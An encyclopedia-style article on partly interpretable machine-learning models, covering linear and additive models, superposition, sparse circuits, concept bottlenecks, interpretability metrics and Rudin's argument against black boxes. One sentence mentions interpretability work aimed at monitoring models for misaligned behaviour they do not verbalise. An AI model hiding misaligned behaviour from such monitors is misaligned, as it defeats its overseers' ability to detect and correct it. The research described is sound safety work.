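# Quasi-interpretable models: structures between transparent and opaque

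## Between transparent and opaque models

A quasi-interpretable model is a machine-learning model in which some components or steps have a meaning that a person can state and check. The others have no meaning, or none that anyone has found yet. These models lie between formulas short enough to work out by hand and large neural networks that compute their answers with billions of unlabelled numbers.

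Suppose a hospital uses a model at the readable end of the range to predict which patients are likely to return within a month. The model starts from 1 point, adds 2 points for every admission in the past year, and adds 3 if the patient lives alone. Someone with two past admissions who lives alone scores 1 + (2 × 2) + 3 = 8. A nurse can check that sum and see that one fewer admission would lower the score by exactly 2 points, for this patient or any other.

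The rule is a linear model of the form f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ. The X's are the inputs, β is the starting value, and each weight w sets how strongly one input counts. In machine learning, a training procedure finds β and the weights from past cases. *ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) attributes the readability of linear models to a few properties of this form: each weight has a plain meaning, the inputs do not interact, and a given change in an input has the same effect everywhere. Someone who knows how the model behaves at one point therefore knows how it behaves at every point.

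Even these models vary in how readable they are. A linear model with four thousand inputs has the same form as the hospital's rule, but nobody could keep track of how it behaves, so Räz treats understanding as declining as the number of inputs grows. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) raises a different objection, which is that a sum of unlike things gives at best a "quasi-explanation" of the result. The hospital's rule is such a sum because it adds admissions and living arrangements.

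A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, is also a formula with weights. Its developers write the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, so they specify "how models learn, but not what they learn" (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each unit in the resulting network connects to thousands of others, and most units seem to do many different jobs.

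"Quasi-interpretable" has no fixed technical meaning, and researchers use several names for models between transparent and opaque. *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) credits most of a prediction to single inputs through a readable model and uses a black box to add the effects of inputs in combination. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) also pairs a readable model with an opaque one. Work on language models prefers "intrinsically interpretable", used in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), or "inherently interpretable", used in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). Both terms describe where the readability comes from, and neither implies that a person can read the whole model. The concept-based designs that Madsen and colleagues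 build on include a channel for whatever their concepts miss. A plainer name for the whole family is "partly readable models", meaning models in which a person can follow some components or steps but not all. The remainder is the part of the computation or output that the readable part does not account for.

### How a transformer computes

Much of the debate concerns the transformer, the type of network that underlies current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. This running total is called the residual stream. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) compare it to a shared memory in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, because layers add to the stream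 and do not wholly overwrite it.

A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, so the computation at "it" can depend on an earlier noun. The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on each position separately, and its hidden units are the neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers in the stream by its incoming weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, which in the simplest case turns negative numbers into zero. (Many newer models multiply two such sums together.) The output is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations vary with the input.

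A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The MLP's whole output is the sum of these products over all its neurons.

After the last layer, the model uses its final hidden state, a vector *h*, to compute a score called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. Each token *y* has a row of weights *W_y*, and its logit is the dot product *h* · *W_y*, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If *h* were (2, 1), a token with the row (1, 1) would score 3 and a token with the row (−1, 0) would score −2. The model then converts the logits into probabilities, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

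Since *h* is a sum of everything the layers have added, each logit is a sum too. If we ignore a rescaling step that most transformers apply before the output, a neuron adds *a* × (*v* · *W_y*) directly to the logit of token *y*. A person can therefore, in principle, explain some terms of the sum and leave the others unexplained. A neuron also affects the logits indirectly, because later layers take its vector as part of their input and transform it in ways that no simple sum captures.

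### Polysemantic units and superposition

Knowing the arithmetic a neuron performs does not explain what the neuron represents. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that a unit or a direction inside the model represents. A network would be easiest to read if it had one neuron for each feature. Early studies did find neurons that matched recognisable concepts, but they also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the most famous one, a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

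Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends partly on what one takes to be a single thing, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) stress in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. It also depends on whether one looks at the neuron's inputs or its effect on the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that pushes the model towards the token "John" on two prompts with little in common, one about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

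The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting them overlap. For example, two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features could share them at angles of 120 degrees, along (0, 1), (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5). To test for a feature, the network takes the dot product of the stored vector and that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, the result is 1 for the first and −0.5 for each of the others, and a function that sets negative values to zero removes the error. If the first and second are both present, the stored vector is their sum, (0.87, 0.5), and the result is only about 0.5 for each of those two.

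Overlap therefore does little harm unless features often occur together. It also makes the units hard to interpret. In the example, the second coordinate changes with all three features, so anyone looking at it alone would see a polysemantic unit. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones, which is why the hypothesis seemed plausible for large models.

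If superposition is right, reading neurons one at a time is the wrong method. Much of the field drew that conclusion and turned to feature dictionaries, which are second models, such as sparse autoencoders, that learn to rewrite a network's activations as a few active features. But superposition is one theory of what causes polysemanticity, the observed tendency of single neurons to respond to more than one thing. Cammarata accepts that many neurons are polysemantic but rejects the theory, arguing that most of them began with one function and expanded into closely related ones.

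### Where partial readability comes from

One source of readability is a restricted form. A generalized additive model, for example, gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so a person can plot and inspect every curve. A second source is sparsity, which can apply to weights, where most connections are permanently zero, or to activations, where only a few units are active on any one input. OpenAI used weight sparsity to train language models in which each neuron had a few dozen connections. A third source is structured features. A concept bottleneck model, for example, must first predict labelled properties of a bird, such as wing colour, and then name the species from those properties.

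Gao and colleagues survey designs for language models and sort them more finely, into five principles, each with its own price.

| Principle | What the designer does | Example | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Builds the model from operations with a clear mathematical meaning | Generalized additive models | Less expressive power, less efficient training |
| Concept alignment | Ties internal variables to human concepts | Concept bottlenecks | Extra labelling, limits on what the model can represent |
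| Representational decomposability | Splits internal vectors into parts that a person can change separately | Backpack models, which add up fixed "sense vectors" for each word | Separation is hard to enforce without much supervision |
| Explicit modularization | Divides the work among modules and lets a router choose a few for each input | Mixture-of-experts models | Routing complicates training |
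| Latent sparsity induction | Keeps a standard architecture but suppresses most connections or activity | Weight-sparse transformers | Harder training, possible loss of robustness |

The principles overlap, and Gao and colleagues classify each method by the mechanism that contributes most to making it readable. Not every model in a class is readable. For example, developers build most mixture-of-experts models for efficiency and set the routing to balance the load across experts, so an expert may not correspond to any recognisable subject.

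### Built-in and recovered structure

A designer can train readable structure into a network, or a researcher can try to recover it from a finished one. Gao and colleagues separate the two approaches with a test of causal necessity. They call a method intrinsic if its readable components lie on the path that computes the output, so that a change to them directly changes the output, and post hoc otherwise.

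A concept bottleneck model computes its answer from the concept values, so if a person switches wing colour from "red" to "brown", the model uses the new value. A probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property in a network's activations, is post-hoc. It may show that the network holds information about French, but anyone can change the probe's output or delete the probe without affecting the network. Feature dictionaries are also post-hoc, because they approximate the activations with some error. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can narrow the gap between post-hoc descriptions and the network's computation by intervening on the network's own components, though the findings tend to be so fine-grained that they are hard to combine into an account of the whole network.

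Hybrids complicate the division. Some concept bottlenecks have a side channel, so the output *y* = *f*(*c*, *z*) depends on both the named concepts *c* and an unlabelled vector *z*. Gao and colleagues count these models as intrinsic because changing *c* still changes the output, but note that they give up some fidelity for capability. A model could therefore pass the test even if its output depended mostly on *z*, since the test checks whether a component has an effect but doesn't measure how much of the behaviour it explains.

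Ordinary neurons make it harder to separate models built to be readable from other models. They are part of the computation in every transformer, and switching them off changes the output, but nobody designed them to be readable. Gao and colleagues even list gated units, in which one computed number scales another up or down, under latent sparsity. These units are common in today's language models, and Tigges and colleagues study them in a model that its makers did not train to be readable.

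### Five positions and three questions

Advocates of restricted formulas argue that, for serious decisions, one should from the start train a model that a person can follow, because its explanation is then the computation itself. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, keep the large network but route its predictions through named concepts, which are internal variables that training ties to human labels. OpenAI's researchers favour sparse training, which they expect to yield circuits (small sets of units and connections that carry out one behaviour) simple enough to trace. Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, propose to read ordinary networks as they are, because they think most neurons make sense to anyone with good tools. Sceptics object that a component may be sparse, separate and causally active without matching anything a person can name.

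These positions differ on what a model loses by being made readable, whether the readable part produces the behaviour, and what a partial reading can be used for. Madsen and colleagues report a small penalty that does not grow with scale, whereas OpenAI found that for a model of fixed size, more sparsity meant less capability. Reading an ordinary network does not reduce its capability, but the reader has to work with whatever structure training left.

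The dispute over whether the readable part performs the model's computation is sharpest for ordinary neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) responded to the Goodfire researchers with new measurements. In these, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a greater number of them, so a person would have more to read.

Someone who wants a guarantee about everything a model might do needs far more of it to be readable than someone who wants to trace one fault. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they do not put into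 words and finding the causes of unwanted actions.

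## Criteria for judging a partly readable model

Researchers often mean different things when they call a model interpretable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) examined the reasons papers gave for wanting interpretability, found them diverse and sometimes conflicting, and concluded that any claim that a model is interpretable should fix a specific definition. A claim about a partly readable model also has to state which part is readable and how much of the output that part accounts for.

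### The whole, the parts and the training

Lipton separates three notions of transparency. One is simulatability, which a model has if a person can take in the whole model at once. Given the inputs and the weights, the person could work through every step of a prediction in reasonable time. The hospital's readmission rule easily meets this standard. But a large model may need only a few steps for each prediction. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and a tree with 20 levels can have over a million end points, yet each patient passes through only 20 questions. Someone could check one prediction by hand without understanding the tree as a whole.

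Decomposability requires every input, weight and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. A linear model with thousands of inputs could meet this standard if each input were a plain quantity such as blood pressure, while a model with ten inputs would fail if they were anonymous codes. Even a weight that looks sensible can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking flu risk to vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

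Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will settle on a single best solution, even on new data, but nobody can give the same guarantee for deep networks.

Lipton uses these distinctions to dispute the common belief that linear models are always easier to interpret than neural networks. A very deep tree or a linear model with very many inputs may be harder to simulate than a compact network. Linear models also tend to need heavily processed inputs to match a deep network's accuracy, so they lose decomposability. Decomposability is the most useful of these notions for partly readable models, because it can hold for some components and fail for others. Simulatability is a property of the whole model, so a model with a large uninterpreted part cannot have it.

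### How people grasp a formula

Räz accepts that interpretability is several things but denies that this makes it ill-defined. For each class of model, Räz argues, one can state quite precisely what a person understands and how. The account covers only the function that a trained model computes, meaning how its output varies with its inputs, and sets aside whether the output is true of the world. People grasp such a function by changing the inputs and watching the result, picturing its shape, or reasoning from how it is written.

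Linear models and small decision trees are both highly readable, but for different reasons: a linear model because it is a sum, and a tree because of how it divides up the possible cases. Suppose the hospital used a tree that first checks whether a patient has had more than two admissions, and predicts a 40 per cent chance of return if so. If not, it checks whether the patient lives alone, and predicts 20 per cent for yes and 8 per cent for no. Anyone can follow these steps, but someone who notices that a second admission makes no difference to the prediction could not guess that a third makes a large one. In a linear model, each additional admission changes the prediction by the same amount, so a reader can safely infer the effect of a third from the effect of a second.

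Räz looked for a mathematical property that would explain both cases and did not find one. Small trees are generally not linear, smooth or even continuous. The only functions that belong to both families are constants, which give everyone the same prediction.

Generalized additive models give each input its own curve, which keeps part of what makes linear models readable. If the hospital's model had this form, ageing from 60 to 70 would add the same number of points for every patient, but ageing from 70 to 80 might add a different number. A person can still study one input at a time, but can no longer infer the whole curve from one stretch of it.

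Multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS, give up some of the additivity as well. They build the prediction from straight-line segments and products of segments, so the effect of age can depend on the number of admissions. They remain readable because a person can group the terms by number of inputs and plot at least those with one or two.

Räz draws four dimensions of readability from these cases. A model becomes harder to read as the number of inputs grows, the model gets larger, the effects of single inputs become less linear, and the interactions between inputs become more complex. Deep networks do badly on all four. The dimensions do not combine into one grade, however. A small decision tree can involve interactions among several inputs and remain easy to follow, because each interaction is a chain of yes-or-no questions.

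### Tests with people and tests without

A person might understand a model perfectly and still learn nothing useful from it. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*, therefore judge an interpretation by three standards. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the world. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevance is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about. A doctor diagnosing one patient and an engineer checking for racial bias need different information from the same model, so an interpretation can be relevant to one but not the other.

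*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) criticizes much of the field for relying on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it" and proposes three levels of evaluation for interpretability.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with the people who will use it, on their real work. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose, the evaluation measures whether they diagnose better with it. A good baseline is how much an explanation written by a human expert would have helped them. Such experiments are slow and expensive, but they directly measure how well the system serves its purpose.

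Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, usually with lay people. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must say what change to the input would alter it.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers use a formal property, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights, as a stand-in for readability, without testing people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the class of model. Without that validation, researchers can't tell whether a better score means that anyone understands the model better. It is also unclear how to compare different kinds of simplicity, such as using few features and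 reasoning from few typical examples. Most of the measures that researchers apply to language models are functionally grounded.

### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues give the most explicit definition of an inherently interpretable language model. Its training procedure must produce models that meet five conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | Example of failure |
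|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output | A probe detects French in a network's activations, but the network's output does not depend on the probe |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out | "Sports" has a large score in the explanation, but removing it barely changes the output |
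| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the kind of change that the test makes | The test replaces a word with a blank symbol that never occurred in training |
| Interpretation | Each label accurately describes what its variable encodes | A variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender |
| Coverage | The explained variables account for at least a chosen share of the output, and the explanation states the remainder | The explanation is exact, but nearly all of the output comes from the remainder |

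Agreement has a precise form. Let Δ be the measured change in a token's logit after an intervention, and let Δ̂ be the change that the explanation implies, worked out without running the altered model. The condition is

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance that the evaluator chooses. Validity matters because a model's response to something it never met in training may reflect how it handles strange inputs and not the role of the part under test.

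Madsen and colleagues use the term causal faithfulness for the combination of nativeness, agreement and validity. A model can be causally faithful even when its labels are wrong. If the "sports" variable also encodes gender, the explanation may perfectly predict the effect of removing that variable but still give readers a false idea of what the model used. Leakage is information carried by a concept variable but not described by its label.

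Madsen and colleagues tested their labels, which a language model had written, in a human-grounded study. Annotators saw the words that were unusually common in texts tagged with a given concept and named the concept themselves. Other annotators then rated several candidate names for each word list from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. Over 34 concepts, the machine-written labels averaged 3.98 and the human-written ones 3.50, while labels borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less. These ratings are good evidence that the labels are sensible names for topics in text, but weaker evidence for the interpretation condition, because the annotators judged words from tagged documents and not the variable inside a trained model. Madsen and colleagues also have a language model check whether the tokens that a concept's variable most strongly promotes match its label. This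 check does examine the trained variable, but it could easily miss a faint trace of gender in "sports".

Whether a model meets the definition depends on the question that the explanation answers, the permitted interventions, the labels, the tolerance and the required share, all of which somebody chooses in advance. A model may meet it for questions about which concepts contributed to an output but not for questions about which input words did. Two developers could also use the same term for models that meet very different thresholds. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are partial, writing that "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". Their concept module comes after the main stack of transformer layers, so its explanations show how much the concept "sports" added to an output but not how those layers produced "sports".

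### A worked example

Suppose a model with such a module gives the token "goal" a logit of 3.0, made up as follows.

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "Sports" | 1.2 |
| Other named concepts | 0.6 |
| Unnamed concepts | 0.7 |
| Remainder | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.0 |

The named concepts contribute 1.8, so coverage is 1.8 / 3.0, or 60 per cent, if it includes only what a person can read. Madsen and colleagues also count the unnamed concepts, which are variables that the model learned without human labels. This raises coverage to (1.8 + 0.7) / 3.0, or 83 per cent. An evaluator who required 80 per cent would therefore fail the model on the first measure and pass it on the second. The higher figure measures how much of the output passes through separate, adjustable variables, and the lower one measures how much of it anyone can put into words.

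Contributions can also be negative, which makes plain percentages misleading. If named concepts added 4.0, unnamed ones added 1.0 and the remainder subtracted 2.0, the logit would again be 3.0, and the named and unnamed concepts together would seem to account for 167 per cent of it. Madsen and colleagues avoid this by using absolute values, which gives (4.0 + 1.0) / (4.0 + 1.0 + 2.0), or 71 per cent. But they sum the named concepts before taking the absolute value, so two large named concepts that cancelled each other would add nothing to the score.

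To test agreement, a person removes "sports" and runs the model again. The explanation predicts that the logit of "goal" will change by −1.2. Suppose it falls to 2.1, a change of −0.9. The gap is |−0.9 − (−1.2)| = 0.3, which is within a tolerance of 0.5 but not one of 0.1. In terms of odds, the explanation predicts that the odds of "goal" against any token whose own logit stays the same will drop to about 30 per cent of their earlier value, but they drop to about 41 per cent.

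Such a gap could arise if the person removed "sports" at an earlier layer, because later layers could partly make up for the loss, perhaps through a related concept such as "football". Removing "sports" from the final sum while leaving everything else fixed would produce no gap, because only addition follows. The result of an agreement test therefore depends on where and how someone intervenes, and a report of the result should include both.

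Both coverage figures are calculated from the first run alone, so the second run's results could not change them. Every number in the example would also be the same if "sports" were actually tracking gender.

### Scoring descriptions automatically

Many networks have no built-in labels, so researchers have to add descriptions of the units. Because each layer has thousands of units, they usually have a language model write the descriptions and then test them.

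*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) uses a typical version of the test. A language model looks at the texts on which a neuron is most active and writes a description. It then receives 20 new texts, 10 on which the neuron is active and 10 on which it is silent, and must sort them using the description alone. If it sorted 9 of the active texts and 8 of the silent ones correctly, the neuron would score 17/20, or 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5 on average. The procedure resembles Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation, with a language model in place of the human participant. The paper cites earlier evidence that the procedure's scores track human judgements closely.

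Sorting whole texts, as here, is called detection, one of several variants. In fuzzing, the scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description. In simulation, the scorer predicts the unit's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values, which ranges from −1 to 1 (*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, 2026). All three scores depend on which texts the researchers use. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore defines the detection score for a stated population of texts, so readers know where it applies.

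A description can score high without being good, for example because it is too broad. If a neuron responds only to tennis, the label "sports" still matches every text that activates it. The label also wrongly matches few of the texts that don't activate it, if those are sampled at random, because most random texts have nothing to do with sport. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) counters this by also having a model write new texts from the description and checking whether the neuron responds to them. The neuron would not respond to new texts about football, which would show that the label is too broad.

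One description may also fit many units equally well. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) describes a collection in which more than 100 features had the label "plural nouns". A score of 0.95 for one of them would show that the label predicts when that feature is active, but not what distinguishes it from the others or why the network has so many.

The number of marks in a text can also reveal the answer to a fuzzing test. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) studied stored fuzzing tests for 500 features from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Texts on which a feature was inactive had 3.6 marks on average, while those on which it was active had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the feature's description. This rule had an advantage because Chen supplied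 the number of marks in the inactive texts. But a second rule without that information still reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

Chen concludes that the level of such a score reveals little about the description, though the experiments did not show that rankings of features by score are wrong. The proposed remedy is to count a score as evidence only if it beats the best rule that never reads the description and loses that advantage when another unit's description is swapped in. Counting marks works only when the texts carry marks, so it does not affect plain detection, but the remedy is still worth applying there because other cues may exist.

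### Judging a circuit

To check whether a circuit really carries out a behaviour, researchers switch off parts of the network and watch the probability of the expected next token. Korznikov and colleagues use two ratios:

faithfulness F = P(only the circuit active) / P(full model)

completeness C = P(circuit switched off) / P(full model)

Suppose the full model gives the token "eat" a probability of 0.80. With everything outside the circuit switched off, the probability is 0.76, so F = 0.95. With only the circuit switched off, it is 0.16, so C = 0.20, meaning the rest of the network still produces 20% of the original probability. A perfect circuit would have F = 1 and C = 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name. F can exceed 1 if the neurons outside the circuit lower the token's probability on balance. For example, if the circuit alone gave "eat" a probability of 0.88,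 F would be 1.1.

Faithfulness here is narrower than the faithfulness of an explanation in general. It means only that the selected parts reproduce an output, which a researcher could establish without knowing what the parts represent.

The ratios also depend on what "switched off" means. Korznikov and colleagues set neurons to zero, while Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, freeze them at their average value over the training data. Neither team trained its network to handle neurons being switched off in this way, so neither test strictly meets Madsen and colleagues' validity condition. Zero is an ordinary value in Korznikov and colleagues' main network, though, because only eight neurons per layer are active at any one token.

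Circuit size is the simplest measure and the easiest to misread. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI count edges, meaning non-zero weights between two nodes, in the smallest circuit they can find that performs a task to a set standard, then average over 20 small programming tasks. Korznikov and colleagues count neurons. These units do not convert neatly. A single neuron that reads from one channel of the residual stream and writes to another counts as one neuron by the second method, but as three nodes and two edges by the first. Size also depends on the standard of performance, since adding edges can nearly always make a circuit more accurate. Comparing the circuit sizes of two models is therefore meaningful only if both had to do the same tasks equally well.

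### When the criteria disagree

The parts of a sparse model may not have clear meanings. A circuit of three neurons could have perfect faithfulness and completeness even if every description of those neurons scored no better than chance. Korznikov and colleagues note that the active units in mixture-of-experts models remain polysemantic, and that designs that only reduce neuron activity can hide polysemantic neurons without removing them. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", so they also spent about one researcher-day per circuit working out by hand what the components of three circuits did. When they checked one circuit against ordinary training data, some of its components kept a single meaning but others did not, which shows that an interpretation that holds within a task can fail outside it.

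A unit can have an accurate description and still have little effect on the model's output. For example, a neuron might be active on French text and almost nowhere else, with a description score of 0.95. But if the vector it writes to the residual stream barely affects any token's logit, and later layers don't use it, deleting the neuron would change almost nothing. Description scores can't reveal this because they concern when a unit is active, not what its activity does. *Semantic Regexes* tests the effect separately by raising a feature's activity while the model writes and checking whether the resulting text fits the description, a test the French neuron would fail.

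## The case for restricting the model's formula

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that models used to decide parole, credit or medical treatment should have a form people can inspect. The usual alternative is to train a black box for accuracy and then fit a second, simpler model to explain it. Rich Caruana and collaborators developed a well-known family of inspectable models and used it to predict pneumonia risk and hospital readmission.

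Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post-hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs. If it matched the black box on every input, it would be the same function, and nobody would need the black box. If it matches on 90 per cent of inputs, it is wrong on the other 10 per cent, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.

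An explanation can also match a model's outputs while computing them differently. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Because the linear model depended on race, ProPublica claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other inputs that correlate with race, in which case the linear model approximated its scores using a variable that COMPAS does not use.

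Opacity also causes practical problems. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who cannot see the formula may not know to consider it separately. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries, so if clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent.

Rudin's alternative is a list of three rules that a learning algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it, so the comparison is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity.

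Rudin suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

### Why an accurate readable model may exist

Both proposals assume that readable models can often compete. Rudin's reason is the Rashomon effect, a name that the statistician Leo Breiman gave to the existence of many different models with nearly the same accuracy. For a class of models F, a measure of error L and a reference model f\*, usually the best one available, the Rashomon set is

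{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + θ }

where θ is the extra error that the user will accept. If the best model errs on 30 per cent of cases and θ is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model that errs on at most 31 per cent. When the set is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably contains a readable model.

Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* why a simple function nearly as accurate as a complicated one probably exists. If a complicated function can change slightly without losing much accuracy, it has a neighbourhood of functions that are nearly as good. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones closely, so a large enough neighbourhood will include some of them.

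Noise makes large Rashomon sets more likely. Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, so a flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data and then do badly on new patients. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes how analysts who notice this problem switch to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share of the models perform nearly as well as the best one.

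The argument is weaker when the data contain no noise. In image recognition, for example, a picture of a chair always shows a chair, and Rudin accepts that complex networks have a real advantage on such problems. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) applies the same point to explanations. A black box always gives the same output for the same input, so its outputs contain no noise, and a simple model that imitates them will generally lose accuracy, even though a simple model trained on the real, noisy outcomes may lose none.

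The argument makes an accurate simple model likely under certain conditions, but does not guarantee one for a given data set. Nor is a mathematically simpler function always one that a person can follow. Finding the model can be hard as well. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, so the algorithm uses theorems to eliminate most of them without evaluating them. It solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

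Breiman took the same effect as a warning that two equally accurate models can suggest different causes. A readable model shows how it reaches its predictions, but an equally accurate one might rely on other inputs. Rudin agrees and would use other methods to study causes.

### From single curves to networks of curves

Rudin considers linear models too simple for most uses. The risk of reoffending, for example, should fall with age and then level off, which no straight line can do. A generalized additive model, or GAM, can:

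g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a curve for one input. The link function g lets the sum take any value. For a yes-or-no outcome, y is a probability and g(y) is the logarithm of the odds.

Suppose the hospital replaces its points rule with a GAM whose starting value is −3.0.

| Input | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Age | 0 under 60; 0.3 from 60 to 74; 0.5 from 75 |
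| Admissions in the past year | 0 for none; 0.2 for one; 1.0 for two or more |
| Lives alone | 0.5 |

A 78-year-old with two admissions who lives alone scores −3.0 + 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.5 = −1.0, which gives a 27 per cent chance of returning. A 50-year-old with the same history who also lives alone scores −1.5, or 18 per cent. Living alone adds 0.5 for both, and a doctor can judge each row of the table without looking at the others.

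Now suppose that living alone is especially risky in old age, so the hospital adds 1.0 for patients who are 75 or over and live alone. The older patient's score rises to 0, or 50 per cent. Living alone now adds 1.5 for this patient and 0.5 for the younger one, but the row for living alone still shows 0.5. The hospital could get the same predictions by putting 1.5 in that row and subtracting 1.0 for people under 75 who live alone. So once a model contains interactions, a single curve no longer gives the effect of its input, and its shape depends partly on how the designer divides the total effect between the curve and the interactions.

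A GAM with such pairwise terms is a GA²M, which Caruana and colleagues introduced in 2013:

g(y) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A person can plot each pairwise term as a heat map or contour map. With 20 inputs, there are 190 possible pairs. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a popular implementation, builds its curves and maps from many small decision trees. By default it includes five pairs per input, so a model with 20 inputs would have 100 maps.

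A function can be plotted and still be hard to check. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) trained an EBM to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic and found irregular curves for age and fare that obscured the underlying trend. Koike's own models allow only smooth hills and valleys, each over one pair of inputs. Three of these were enough for a readable Titanic model, including a valley for adults in third class. For one passenger, the three terms were 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097, so the second accounted for nearly all of the prediction. Adding them to the starting value of −0.010 gives about −1.92, or a 13 per cent chance of survival.

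Neural additive models keep the GAM formula but compute each curve with a small neural network. Nobody needs to read the networks' weights, because each network takes only one input and its curve can be plotted completely.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, go further by passing sums of curves through more curves:

f(x) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p) ), with q running from 1 to 2n + 1 and p from 1 to n

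Each φ and each Φ is a function of one variable, so a person can still plot all of them. With 10 inputs, the formula has 210 inner curves and 21 outer ones. But the curves no longer show separate effects. For example, a KAN can compute multiplication with straight lines inside and parabolas outside, because xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)². No single plot shows that the effect of x depends on y, so a person has to work that out from the whole formula.

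Researchers can sometimes prune a trained KAN and replace its curves with standard functions, which leaves a short equation. But Gao and colleagues cite findings that KANs are slow and unstable to train, and often do worse than ordinary networks as the model or the number of inputs grows.

### Leaving part of the work to a black box

Some designers keep the readable formula and let an opaque model handle what it misses. The Partially Interpretable Estimators, or PIE, of Wang and colleagues do this within every prediction:

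f(x) = Σ πⱼ(xⱼ) + κ(x)

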